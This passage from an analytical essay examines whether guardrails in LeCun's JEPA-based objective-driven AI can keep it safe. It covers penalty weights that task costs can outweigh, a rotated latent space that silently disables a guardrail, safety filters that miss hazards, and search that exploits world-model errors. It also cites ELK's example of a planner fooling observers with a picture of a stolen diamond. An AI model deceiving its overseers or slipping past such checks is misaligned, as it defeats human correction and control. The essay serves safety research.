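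Trial and error depends on the premise about correction, since engineers can't fix a guardrail in an agent they can't stop. LeCun plans to make submission a guardrail, but if submission is one more cost term, it works only when the premises about costs and predictions hold, which is when people least need to intervene. None of the problems LeCun lists concerns shutdown, the relative weight of guardrails, or actions that bypass the planner.

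### How much the premises have to deliver

How often the premises must hold depends on the conclusion drawn from them. The modest conclusion, that objective-driven AI is easier to steer, requires only that changing a cost usually changes behaviour in the intended direction. Existing planners give this limited support, since they can pursue a new goal image from researchers without retraining. But a system that is easy to steer can still be dangerous, as cars are.

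The claim that such systems are safer than language models is comparative, so establishing it requires counting harmful outcomes for both on similar tasks, not just a diagram of modules. The claim could hold even if the premises sometimes fail, as long as the failures are rarer or milder than those of a fine-tuned language model with its developers' checks in place. The podcast description for French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs* attributes to LeCun the view that language models are intrinsically unsafe. Even if they are, a planner with a faulty guardrail could be worse.

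A guarantee is far more demanding, because the first five premises would all have to hold in every situation the agent meets. If each holds in 99% of errands, at least one may fail in as many as 5% of them. LeCun's words "ensure" and "by construction" suggest a guarantee, but his jetliner comparison requires only an extremely low accident rate. Showing such a rate takes a lot of testing. V-JEPA 2-AC's success rates on real robot arms each come from 20 trials, and even 20 flawless trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

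## Guardrails as penalties and guardrails as constraints

LeCun's guardrails protect nobody unless they outweigh the task, and whether they do depends on how the planner takes them into account. It can treat a guardrail as a penalty, multiplying the size of the violation by a weight and adding the result to the task cost:

minimize task cost + w × violation

Or it can treat the guardrail as a hard constraint, discarding every plan that breaks it and choosing the cheapest of the rest:

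minimize task cost, subject to violation = 0

Under a penalty, the planner breaks the guardrail whenever that saves enough on the task. Under a hard constraint, no saving is large enough.

In the equations of LeCun's 2022 paper, guardrails are penalties. Each is a weighted term in a sum, and no equation rules a plan out. LeCun may not have intended much by this, since the same paper uses "reasoning" to mean "constraint satisfaction (or energy minimization)", as if the two were interchangeable. They aren't interchangeable for guardrails, because a plan that violates a guardrail can still have the lowest total if the guardrail is only a term in the sum.

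### What a weight buys

Suppose plan A has a task cost of 10 and violates a guardrail by 0.3, while plan B has a task cost of 16 and no violation. With a guardrail weight of 10, A totals 13 against B's 16, so the planner picks A. With a weight of 30, A totals 19 and the planner picks B. If both task costs are then multiplied by ten, A totals 109 against B's 160, and the planner picks A again, although the guardrail and its weight of 30 have not changed.

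The break-even weight is the extra task cost of the safe plan divided by the violation it avoids, which is 6 / 0.3 = 20 at first and 60 / 0.3 = 200 after the change. Designers therefore can't choose a safe weight without knowing how large the task costs will get, and those can grow for trivial reasons. Switching from metres to decimetres multiplies every distance by ten. Telling the robot to hurry might have the same effect if the configurator responds by raising the weight of the task.

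LeCun's precaution is to let the configurator change only the weights of the intrinsic terms, but in the example a change of weight is enough to reverse the choice. Freezing the guardrail weights would not solve this, because the configurator could still raise the weight of the critic term for the current subgoal until it outweighs a guardrail. A useful rule would have to limit the ratio of the critic weight to the guardrail weight, or cap the task cost.

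A large enough weight can make a penalty behave like a constraint. If choosing a safe plan never adds more than 100 to the score before the penalty, and violations smaller than 0.01 don't matter, any weight above 10,000 will do. But the violation is an estimate. At that weight, an error of 0.01 adds 100 to a plan's score, so small errors in the guardrail term would determine which plan is chosen. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) point out that finite penalties do not guarantee that a plan satisfies its constraints, and they built their parking system around hard constraints.

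### Letting training set the weight

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, usually state safety limits as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards, which play the part of task cost with the sign reversed. The constrained version keeps a separate count of safety costs and sets a limit b on it:

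maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here π is the agent's policy, J_R its expected total reward and J_C its expected total safety cost. A common way to solve the problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − b)

Nobody has to guess the multiplier λ, a penalty weight that training raises while the agent's safety cost is above the limit and lowers when the cost is below it. In the example with plans A and B and a limit near zero, λ would rise from 10 until it passed 20, when the planner would switch to B. If the task costs then rose tenfold, λ would rise again until it passed 200.

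That solves the problem of scale, but the agent keeps choosing plan A until the weight is high enough. The weight rises because the agent violates the guardrail, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a home. Designers could freeze λ after training, but then a new task with larger costs could outweigh the guardrail again.

### A car that looks one second ahead

Even an infinite penalty weight can't prevent a violation that the planner doesn't predict. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If its planner predicts only one second ahead, a plan to hold its speed covers 20 metres. With a wall 30 metres away, that plan contains no violation, so it passes any guardrail, whether penalty or constraint. The wall enters the forecast when it is 20 metres away, too late for even full braking to keep the car from hitting it at 14 m/s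 or more.

Existing planners have this weakness. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared its system with a planner that used the benchmark's own simulator as its world model, so the planner's forecasts were exact. That planner still struggled to stay safe among dense or moving obstacles, which the paper attributes to its limited horizon and its lack of a critic for safety costs. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) likewise warns that a planner looking only a few steps ahead may detect violations too late.

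One remedy is a longer horizon. Four seconds would be enough for the car, because it takes that long to stop. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that a long enough finite horizon exists for every unsafe action, citing a car inside its stopping distance and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. The assumption is reasonable for cars but harder to meet for harms that take months to appear, and forecasts get worse as the horizon grows.

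Control engineers have another remedy, the terminal safe set. The planner accepts a plan only if its last state is in this set, meaning that a known backup manoeuvre can keep the system safe indefinitely from there. For the car, the backup is full braking, and the set contains every state in which the gap to the wall is at least v² / 10. A one-second plan at constant speed from 70 metres away ends with a gap of 50 metres, so it passes. The same plan from 50 metres away ends with a gap of 30 metres and fails, so the car has to start braking, although it would not have hit anything within the second. If a later search finds no acceptable plan, the car finishes the last accepted one and then brakes. The guarantee therefore carries over from each round of planning to the next.

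A control barrier function applies a similar test to every action. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment, the action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant (the general form allows other increasing functions of h). The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall at all. For the car, h is the gap minus v² / 10. With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition lets the car accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² when the wall is 100 metres away. At 60 metres the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. Engineers can put this test between any planner and the motors as a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible.

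According to *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), filters like this typically need known states, known dynamics and a hand-designed safe set. Those requirements are awkward for LeCun, who wants a learned world model because nobody can write down the equations for a kitchen. There is also no formula for how close a child can safely be to a mug of coffee, as there is for braking distance.

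LeCun's critic partly serves the same purpose, since it estimates costs beyond the horizon. With enough crashes in its training data, it would assign a high cost to driving at 20 m/s with 30 metres left. But its estimate is just one more weighted term in the sum, so a large enough task cost can outweigh it too.

### Average, probable and worst cases

A planner that forecasts several futures also needs a rule for when a guardrail counts as satisfied. Suppose a route past the child has a 5% chance of a burn, which scores as a violation of 1, and a 95% chance of no violation.

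- An average-case guardrail limits the expected violation. Here that is 0.05, so a limit of 0.1 lets the robot go ahead.
- A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation. With a limit of 1%, the robot has to find another route.
- A worst-case guardrail rejects a plan if any outcome in a stated set breaks the rule. It rejects this route too, provided the set includes the child moving.

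Averaging treats a 5% chance of a serious burn, scored 1, the same as a certain but slight burn scored 0.05. Constrained Markov decision processes use averages, and for this reason Goodall and Belardinelli consider them often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses. Worst-case rules can be too strict, because a child could always run into the robot. Someone has to decide which outcomes to guard against, for example by assuming a top speed for the child.

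Goodall and Belardinelli use a chance constraint on the whole episode and divide the permitted risk among its steps. By the same arithmetic, a household robot that runs 20 errands a day can have only about a 1.4 in a million chance of causing an injury on each errand if the yearly chance is to stay below 1%.

Their system estimates how likely a violation would be if the agent took a proposed action and then followed a backup policy trained only for safety. If that risk exceeds the allowed limit, the backup policy acts instead. With exact knowledge of the environment's probabilities, the agent stayed safe in 99.7–100% of episodes on three small tasks that required 95–99%, and in 95.1% on a fourth that required 96%, a shortfall within the margin of error. When the agent has to learn the probabilities, the proof requires it to try every action, including the dangerous ones, many times in every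 state. The number of repetitions grows with the number of states and with the square of the ratio of the horizon to the tolerated error. For a horizon of 10 steps and an error of 0.01, that square is a million.

The work also shows a limit of LeCun's cost terms. Each term scores one state at a time, but many sensible rules are about sequences, such as turning off the hob within ten minutes of taking the pan away. Goodall and Belardinelli represent such rules with a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through the sequence. In one of their tests, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. LeCun's design could do something similar if the latent state included this record of progress.

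### When every plan breaks a guardrail

With a weighted sum, the planner can always pick the plan with the best score, but hard constraints may rule out every plan, and the planner still has to do something. If the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, every plan ends in a collision. A rule that treats all collisions as equally forbidden gives the planner no reason to brake, although braking would halve the impact speed.

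The planner therefore needs a graded measure of harm for violations it can't avoid, separate from the task cost. A sensible order is to minimize the most serious violation first, then the less serious ones, and to use the task cost only to choose between equally safe plans. Someone has to rank the guardrails in advance for this, but LeCun's two main ones, submission and empathy, need a ranking anyway because they can conflict. The planner should also alert a person when it can't avoid a violation.

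Existing systems have simpler fallbacks. When too few of SafeDreamer's sampled plans meet its cost limit, it ranks all of them by predicted safety cost and ignores the reward. SPOWL, built by Latyshev and colleagues, falls back on a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier. Kim and colleagues' parking system stops the vehicle. Stopping is a good default in a car park and on the usual benchmark, where the robot starts in a safe place and could avoid all costs by staying there. But if a robot carrying hot coffee stops beside a moving child, the child could still bump into it and get burned.

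### Violations that remain after training

Most experiments that combine world models with safety limits use Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots go to a goal, push a box or press buttons among hazards. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the agent in the navigation tasks incurs cost for touching or displacing hazards and for leaving safe regions.

SafeDreamer was the first system to get close to zero cost there using only images. Huang and colleagues cite LeCun's 2022 design as a precursor, but their world model, unlike a JEPA, also learns to reconstruct the images. One version samples plans, keeps those whose predicted cost is under the limit, and picks the ones with the highest reward. Another trains a policy inside the world model with a Lagrange multiplier. That version earned about as much reward as earlier methods at 94.3% lower cost.

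SafeDreamer still committed some violations. On a simulated racetrack, its average cost per episode was 0.43, compared with 56.36 for the same kind of agent without safety training. In a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests but spent an average of 2.2 steps per trip colliding or off the road.

On image-based tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2.0 for the version that samples plans. The learned cost model can assign small positive costs even to perfectly safe states, in which case no plan would meet a limit of zero. A planner with a hard constraint on a learned estimate may need some slack, which can also allow real violations. The version that trains a policy worked with a limit of zero on some tasks, but it needed more training data.

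SPOWL replaces the fixed limit with a comparison. It accepts a plan only if the world model predicts at least as much reward as the average for its safe policy's plans, and no more cost. This avoids having to choose a number, but the less safe the policy is, the more cost the guardrail allows. Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety. The table gives the reward and then the safety cost per episode, after 5 million steps of training.

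| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Point robot, push a box | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Car, goal | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Dog robot, goal | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |
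| Ant robot, goal | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

SPOWL removes about 95% or more of the cost on every task and all of it on none. SafeDreamer's zeros are less impressive than they look, because with the dog and ant robots it failed to learn the task, and an agent that goes nowhere hits nothing. (A rival team ran these tests, without images, so they may not show SafeDreamer at its best.)

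Training is much more dangerous than the final scores suggest. On the first task in the table, SPOWL's average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 units over 5 million steps. LeCun's plan to find good guardrails by trial and error in sandboxes would have to allow for accidents on this scale.

### A hard guardrail on a JEPA

Kim and colleagues have put hard constraints on LeWM, the small JEPA that Maes and colleagues trained from pixels. They trained a copy on parking tasks, froze it, and added two networks. One estimates the vehicle's future motion from the predicted latent states, and the other marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The system measures the errors in its motion forecasts on runs held back from training, and widens every predicted path enough to cover most of those errors. It keeps only the part of a plan that the vehicle can follow and then stop,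 with the whole widened path clear of obstacles.

The shield runs again on the final plan because planners of this type average the best candidates, and the average of two safe plans can be unsafe. If half the good plans pass to the left of a pillar and half to the right, their average goes through the pillar.

When parking a tractor with a trailer, the planner without the shield violated a constraint in 34.4% of trials and succeeded in 60.4%. With the shield, there were no violations and success rose to 82.3%, so avoiding violations did not require completing fewer tasks. Across all three parking environments, Kim and colleagues observed no violations in 288 trials with the shield, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level.

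Nath and colleagues enforce constraints inside the latent space. They train a classifier to recognize latent states that break a rule, such as a height limit for a cube. They render the labelled examples of violations in a simulator, so the robot doesn't have to cause any. They then use held-back data to calibrate the classifier and their estimates of the world model's errors. Their planner ensures, with a chosen probability, that all the states those errors could produce stay inside the safe region. They report better safety than earlier planners on simulated and real robots.

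LeCun's confidence in engineering looks justified for this premise, since designers can take the decisive weight away from the configurator and still use a learned world model. But the guarantee they get is probabilistic, and it depends on conditions that would be hard to meet in a living room. Kim and colleagues assume that obstacles don't move, and their proof covers the vehicle's position only at the end of each block of actions. The proof also requires the errors on the chosen plan to resemble those on the held-back runs, which is a strong assumption when a search has picked that plan out of many. Finally, they could train their added networks on labelled positions and obstacles, but no such labels exist for a guardrail about empathy.

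## Connecting a fixed cost to a learned representation

A guardrail can only test the numbers it receives, whether the planner treats it as a penalty or as a hard constraint. For a camera image x, the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design is

IC(Enc(x)),

and the designers write only IC. Training produces the encoder, Enc. Making IC immutable fixes its formula but not what the formula's inputs stand for, so the premise that the costs read the right facts depends on the learned part as well.

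### Turning the latent space

Suppose a latent state has only two numbers (real ones have many more), and training happens to make the first the distance in metres to the nearest person and the second the hours of battery charge left. The designers notice this and hardwire a guardrail that adds a large cost whenever the first number is below 1. If a child is half a metre away and three hours of charge remain, the latent state is (0.5, 3) and the guardrail adds the cost.

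Now give the latent space a quarter turn, so that (z₁, z₂) becomes (z₂, −z₁), and adapt the predictor to match. If Q is the matrix that performs the turn, the new predictor turns its input back, makes the old forecast and turns the result:

Pred′(z, a) = Q Pred(Q⁻¹z, a)

A rotation preserves distances. If s is the true next latent state and ŝ the old forecast, then

‖Qŝ − Qs‖² = ‖ŝ − s‖²,

so the squared prediction error has not changed at all. But the state beside the child is now (3, −0.5). The guardrail reads 3 and adds no cost. It has become a test for a low battery. A much smaller turn is enough to disable it here: after 10 degrees, the first number beside the child is 1.01, just above the threshold.

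The term that prevents collapse in LeWM's training does not rule this out, because a spread that is equal in every direction stays equal after a rotation. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same freedom in a proof, where the encoder minimizes the training objective under any rotation of its output.

Rotating the representation does not change a task cost that measures distance to a goal image. The planner encodes the goal image with the same encoder it uses for its observations, so the goal and the predicted state rotate together and the distance between them stays the same. A robot with a charged battery would deliver coffee as well as before, and engineers could not tell from its task performance that the guardrail had failed.

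The sudden quarter turn is artificial, since nothing in particular would make training rotate an encoder that already works. But the objective doesn't fix the axes either. Two training runs with different random starting points can produce equally good encoders with different axes, and a guardrail written for one is meaningless in the other.

### Freezing the encoder

The simplest protection is to stop training the encoder, as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC do. The same image then always gives the same latent state. However, LeCun wants agents that keep learning, and a frozen encoder can't learn to represent anything new. The predictor can also still change, and a guardrail on future states depends on the predictor's forecasts.

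Two features of LeCun's 2022 design could work against the freeze. The configurator primes the perception module for each task, and a module primed for mugs might represent the child less precisely. LeCun also lets the gradient of the cost flow back into the perception module to train it. An encoder trained directly to lower the cost could do so by representing a nearby child as a distant one.

Engineers who want the encoder to keep learning can instead refit the guardrail after every update, using a fixed set of images with known distances. In the example, this would easily recover the lost axis. But then the labelled images are the hardwired part, and the function IC, which LeCun describes as untrainable, changes with every update. The images also cover only the situations that someone thought to photograph.

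### What the encoder leaves out

Refitting can't recover a fact that the latent state does not contain. JEPA training encourages the encoder to drop whatever the predictor cannot predict, which could include the behavior of a small child in a living room. Wang and colleagues distinguish what is sufficient for a task from what is sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward and still differ in a fact that the agent needs in order to choose the safe action. For example, the robot can deliver a mug without representing how hot the coffee is.

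Toso and colleagues proved a version of this for unstable modes, which are directions in which a small disturbance keeps growing unless a controller corrects it. The tilt of a pole balanced on a moving cart is an example. They construct a system with an unstable part and a stable part that evolves independently of it. An encoder that outputs only the stable part, suitably rescaled, permits perfect prediction, and its output has the required bell-shaped spread. The encoder therefore minimizes the whole training objective, yet no controller that receives only its output can stabilize the system.

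The proof shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. In a simulated pole-balancing task, a linear controller built on a conventionally trained JEPA failed in all ten trials. Planners that searched through the same kind of model succeeded in 90–100% of trials, so the latent state must have kept some information about the tilt. To fix the problem, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them, which pushes the encoder to keep whatever the actions affect. The linear controller then succeeded in every trial.

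The remedy protects less against hazards that the robot's actions don't move. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a ball through a simulated maze using a world model trained with this kind of action reconstruction. They put a block at a random place in the maze, in plain view of the camera. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and led to a collision in the other.

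A classifier trained to recognize unsafe actions from the planner's latent state gave the action the same label in both scenes of all 600 pairs, unsafe in 484 pairs and safe in the other 116. The encoder probably lost the block because nothing in the training rewarded keeping it. The block can't have been hard to predict, since it stayed still throughout each episode.

Mootz and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it should accept no more than about 2% of unsafe actions. It met that target on average, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block.

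### Ways to ground a cost

Designers can connect a cost to the world in several ways. The table compares them on two rules, one against letting a pan overheat and one against deceiving a person.

| Method | What designers supply | "Too hot" | "Being deceived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | A picture of a state to reach or avoid | Only if the heat is visible | No, because honest and deceptive scenes can look identical |
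| Classifier or probe on latent states | Labelled examples | Yes, if the latent state carries the temperature | Only the kinds of deception that labellers noticed |
| Decoder | Recorded images or measurements, and a rule about them | Yes, on the same condition | Hardly, because recordings don't contain beliefs |
| Object-based state | A list of object types and their properties | Yes, if temperature is one of the properties | Only if the system also estimates what people believe |
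| Language-conditioned cost | A sentence, which a model trained on captioned images compares with the state | Roughly, from signs such as steam | The sentence is easy to write, but captions mostly describe what is visible |
| Sensor | An instrument and a threshold | Yes | No such instrument exists |

Images can specify dangers as well as goals. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user pick an image at run time to define what the robot must avoid. To prepare for this, it treats any image in the training data as a possible constraint. The user doesn't have to put the danger into words, but an image shows a whole scene, so the system has to identify which part is the danger.

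Toso and colleagues call their goal-image cost deliberately simple. For a simulated walking robot, they instead used a decoder, which converts the latent state back into physical quantities, and defined the cost on those. People can inspect a decoder's output, but it has to include a value for every quantity, so if the latent state has lost the child's position, the decoder's value for that position is only a guess.

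Object-based states suit a rule against running people over because they make positions explicit. Wang and colleagues warn that such models may miss objects that are rare or hidden behind others.

A sensor is the most direct way to tell whether a pan is too hot, since its reading needn't pass through an encoder. But it measures only the present temperature, and a planner needs the future temperature, so the world model has to predict the reading. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety system was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials with only a colour camera. The colour-only system often intervened early, but the fallback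 it had learned was to leave the pan where it was.

A simulation shows how such behaviour can arise. A vehicle heats up while it is on a hot area, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it leaves. The safety policy trained on those images keeps the vehicle on the hot area, where it overheats but does not look burnt, because its classifier could learn to recognize overheating only by its appearance.

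The researchers also trained a third version of the pan system, which received only colour images but had to predict infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it couldn't tell exactly how hot the wax was. Using an instrument during training can therefore improve a world model even if the finished robot doesn't carry that instrument.

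In other cases the camera can detect an accident but not predict it. In a second experiment the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The model with only a colour camera predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy lowered its alarm threshold to compensate. It then allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle, the same rate as a model that also had a touch sensor. But it also blocked more harmless movements, allowing the arm to pour from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the model with touch.

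### Latent safety filters

The most developed classifier guardrails are latent safety filters, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. In their main experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. That rule is very hard to write in terms of positions and forces, so the researchers recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, and labelled the images of failures by hand. They trained a DINO-WM world model on the recordings, then trained a classifier ℓ(z) on the frozen encoder's output to give negative values for spills and positive values otherwise.

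The classifier alone would raise the alarm too late. The filter therefore uses the world model to compute a second function,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that, according to the model, a spill is already unavoidable. The function does the job of the hand-designed safe sets that control engineers use. Whenever a controller or a human operator proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state, and if V is too low there, it substitutes the safest action it has learned.

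Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a controller that had learned from demonstrations of a bad lifting technique. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4, only one sweet spilled. In a simulated task that required lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

The filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table, although the training data contained only red bags on a wooden surface. It did not prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the predictor had not been trained on how the stiffer bags move. If so, the classifier could still identify a spill from the M&M's bags,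 but the forecasts it was given were wrong.

A world model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action will end safely. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a model trained without data on a car entering a particular forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving in, the simulated car jumped to a safe place, so a safety filter using the model would have rated a dangerous action as safe. They train several predictors, and their filter treats strong disagreement between them as a failure in itself.

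In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with the new one. Some of the improvement came from attempts that ran out of time instead of failing, whose share rose from 1% to 8%. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss wrong forecasts in familiar situations, where the predictors agree.

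Mootz and colleagues compared three places to use the safety labels in training. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Use of the safety labels | Scene pairs told apart | Block dangers accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the planner's latent state | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Add them to the world model's training | 10% | 12% | 32% |
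| Train a separate encoder | 86% | 3% | 16% |

Adding labels to the world model's training resembles LeCun's suggestion that the model should also predict variables the designers know to be relevant. The labels helped little, though this result comes from a single training run. The separate encoder did much better with a latent state of 20 numbers, compared with 192 in the planner's. With that encoder's filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as with no filter. The other two filters stopped the ball so often that the planner reached only 39% and 32%.

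These results come from one simulated maze, but they suggest giving a guardrail its own encoder. That would depart from LeCun's design, in which every cost uses the same perception module and world model. It would also do less than his guardrails are meant to do, because the separate encoder evaluates only the current image and the next action, and has no predictor to score the later states of a plan.

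### When the agent's concepts change

The general problem is older than JEPAs. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. The new model predicts better, but the goal no longer has a clear meaning in it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, the set of things its model contains, has changed while its goal is still defined in terms of the old one.

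De Blanc tentatively proposes translating between the agent's old and new models. Suppose an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it models as four squares, and it then learns that there are five. A search procedure looks for a mapping that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions and observations as closely as possible. The best mapping matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one and split the new middle square about equally between the two inner squares of the old model, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally impractical for large models.

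The turned latent space is an easy case of an ontological crisis because turning the state back before applying the guardrail is an exact translation. The maze is a hard case because the latent state no longer represents the block, so no translation can recover it.

A goal defined directly on sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because the agent might manipulate whatever produces the readings. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) likewise defines goals over a learned model so that agents won't delude themselves through their own observations. As Hibbard recognizes, the designers then have to specify objects in a model that doesn't exist yet. LeCun's designers would have to do the same.

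Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that part of the difficulty is that people infer much of what they care about, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than observing it. These are variables in people's own models of the world, and an AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this. In Wentworth's example, someone compares pictures from two worlds and ranks the worlds about equal, because the pictures don't show that a genocide is taking place in an obscure country in one of them. An AI trained on such rankings would optimize people's estimates of what they value rather than the things themselves, as *the pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement, points out. The vehicle that stays on the hot area is a simple physical version of this failure.

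Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI protects a diamond in a vault by searching for actions that lead to good predicted camera footage. One such action might be letting a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's latent state may still record that the diamond is gone. The researchers would therefore like to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from that latent state.

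People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand. A reporter that translates what the predictor represents would fit those answers just as well as one that infers what a person watching the footage would believe. The two reporters differ only when the footage misleads people, and the training data contains no correct answers for those cases.

A hand-labelled guardrail against deception has this weakness, because the labellers can't mark the deceptions that fooled them. Guardrails about heat and distance have it much less, because instruments can supply labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement. So the premise is plausible for LeCun's rule about kitchen knives, but much less plausible for submission and empathy.

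One reply to Christiano and colleagues is that their standard, a training method that works even in the worst case, is very high. Engineers might accept a reporter that translates honestly in practice, which could happen if, for instance, translation is easier to learn than imitating a human observer. This isn't guaranteed, but experimenters could test it in settings where they know the truth and the labellers don't.

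Wentworth has proposed a more optimistic idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many different learners in the same world will form similar abstractions, because only a small summary of any object's details matters to things far away from it. If that is right, most capable world models will contain something close to the human concept of a person, and designers could find it with relatively few labeled examples.

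The experiments with latent safety filters give mixed evidence. DINOv2, the encoder in the Skittles experiment, had not been trained for that task, yet a filter trained on red bags worked for green and purple ones. In the maze experiment, two encoders received the same images, but only the one trained on safety labels reliably retained information about the block. The other, which the planner used, was small and had learned from random movements in a single maze, so its failure is weak evidence about more capable systems. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only implies that a concept such as "person" exists somewhere in the latent state. Designers would still have to find that concept, and make sure that it isn't "looks like a person", before hardwiring a cost to it.

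## Plans that exploit the world model's errors

Even a guardrail with a perfect concept of "person" fails if the world model predicts that the child will be somewhere else. The model has to be accurate on the plans that the search selects, which is harder than being accurate on most plans. The search compares many plans and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and a plan's predicted cost can be low either because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it.

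### Why searching selects for error

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally bad plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. The world model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan is no better than the rest, but its estimated cost will on average be about 2.5 below its true cost. With 1,000 plans, the average gap will be about 3.2.

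Plans differ in true cost, so part of a good score usually reflects a real advantage. Let V be the variance of the plans' true costs and E the variance of the model's errors in predicting them. If the costs and errors are both normally distributed, then on average a fraction V/(V + E) of the difference in predicted cost between two plans is real. Early in a search, the candidates vary widely, so V is large and the ranking is mostly right. Later rounds draw candidates close to the best ones found so far. Their true costs are similar, so the errors determine the ranking.

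Under these assumptions, extra searching eventually stops improving the plan but doesn't make it worse. It does make the plan worse when the model has larger errors in places the search hasn't reached yet, because the search can then replace good plans with bad ones that have very optimistic forecasts.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It also resembles a known weakness of image classifiers. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Such an image is called an adversarial example. A planner runs the same kind of search, with actions in place of colours and predicted cost in place of the classifier's score. Tian and colleagues therefore call a plan adversarial if the model predicts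 that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out.

### Searching longer and doing worse

The researchers looked for plans that exploit a world model's errors in three released models: DINO-WM, LeWM and a JEPA-WM. In DINO-WM's Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidate plans per round. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan from the starting position, without replanning, and recorded whether it worked.

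Across 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds, while the predicted cost kept falling. A search of 60 rounds ended at 28%. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall.

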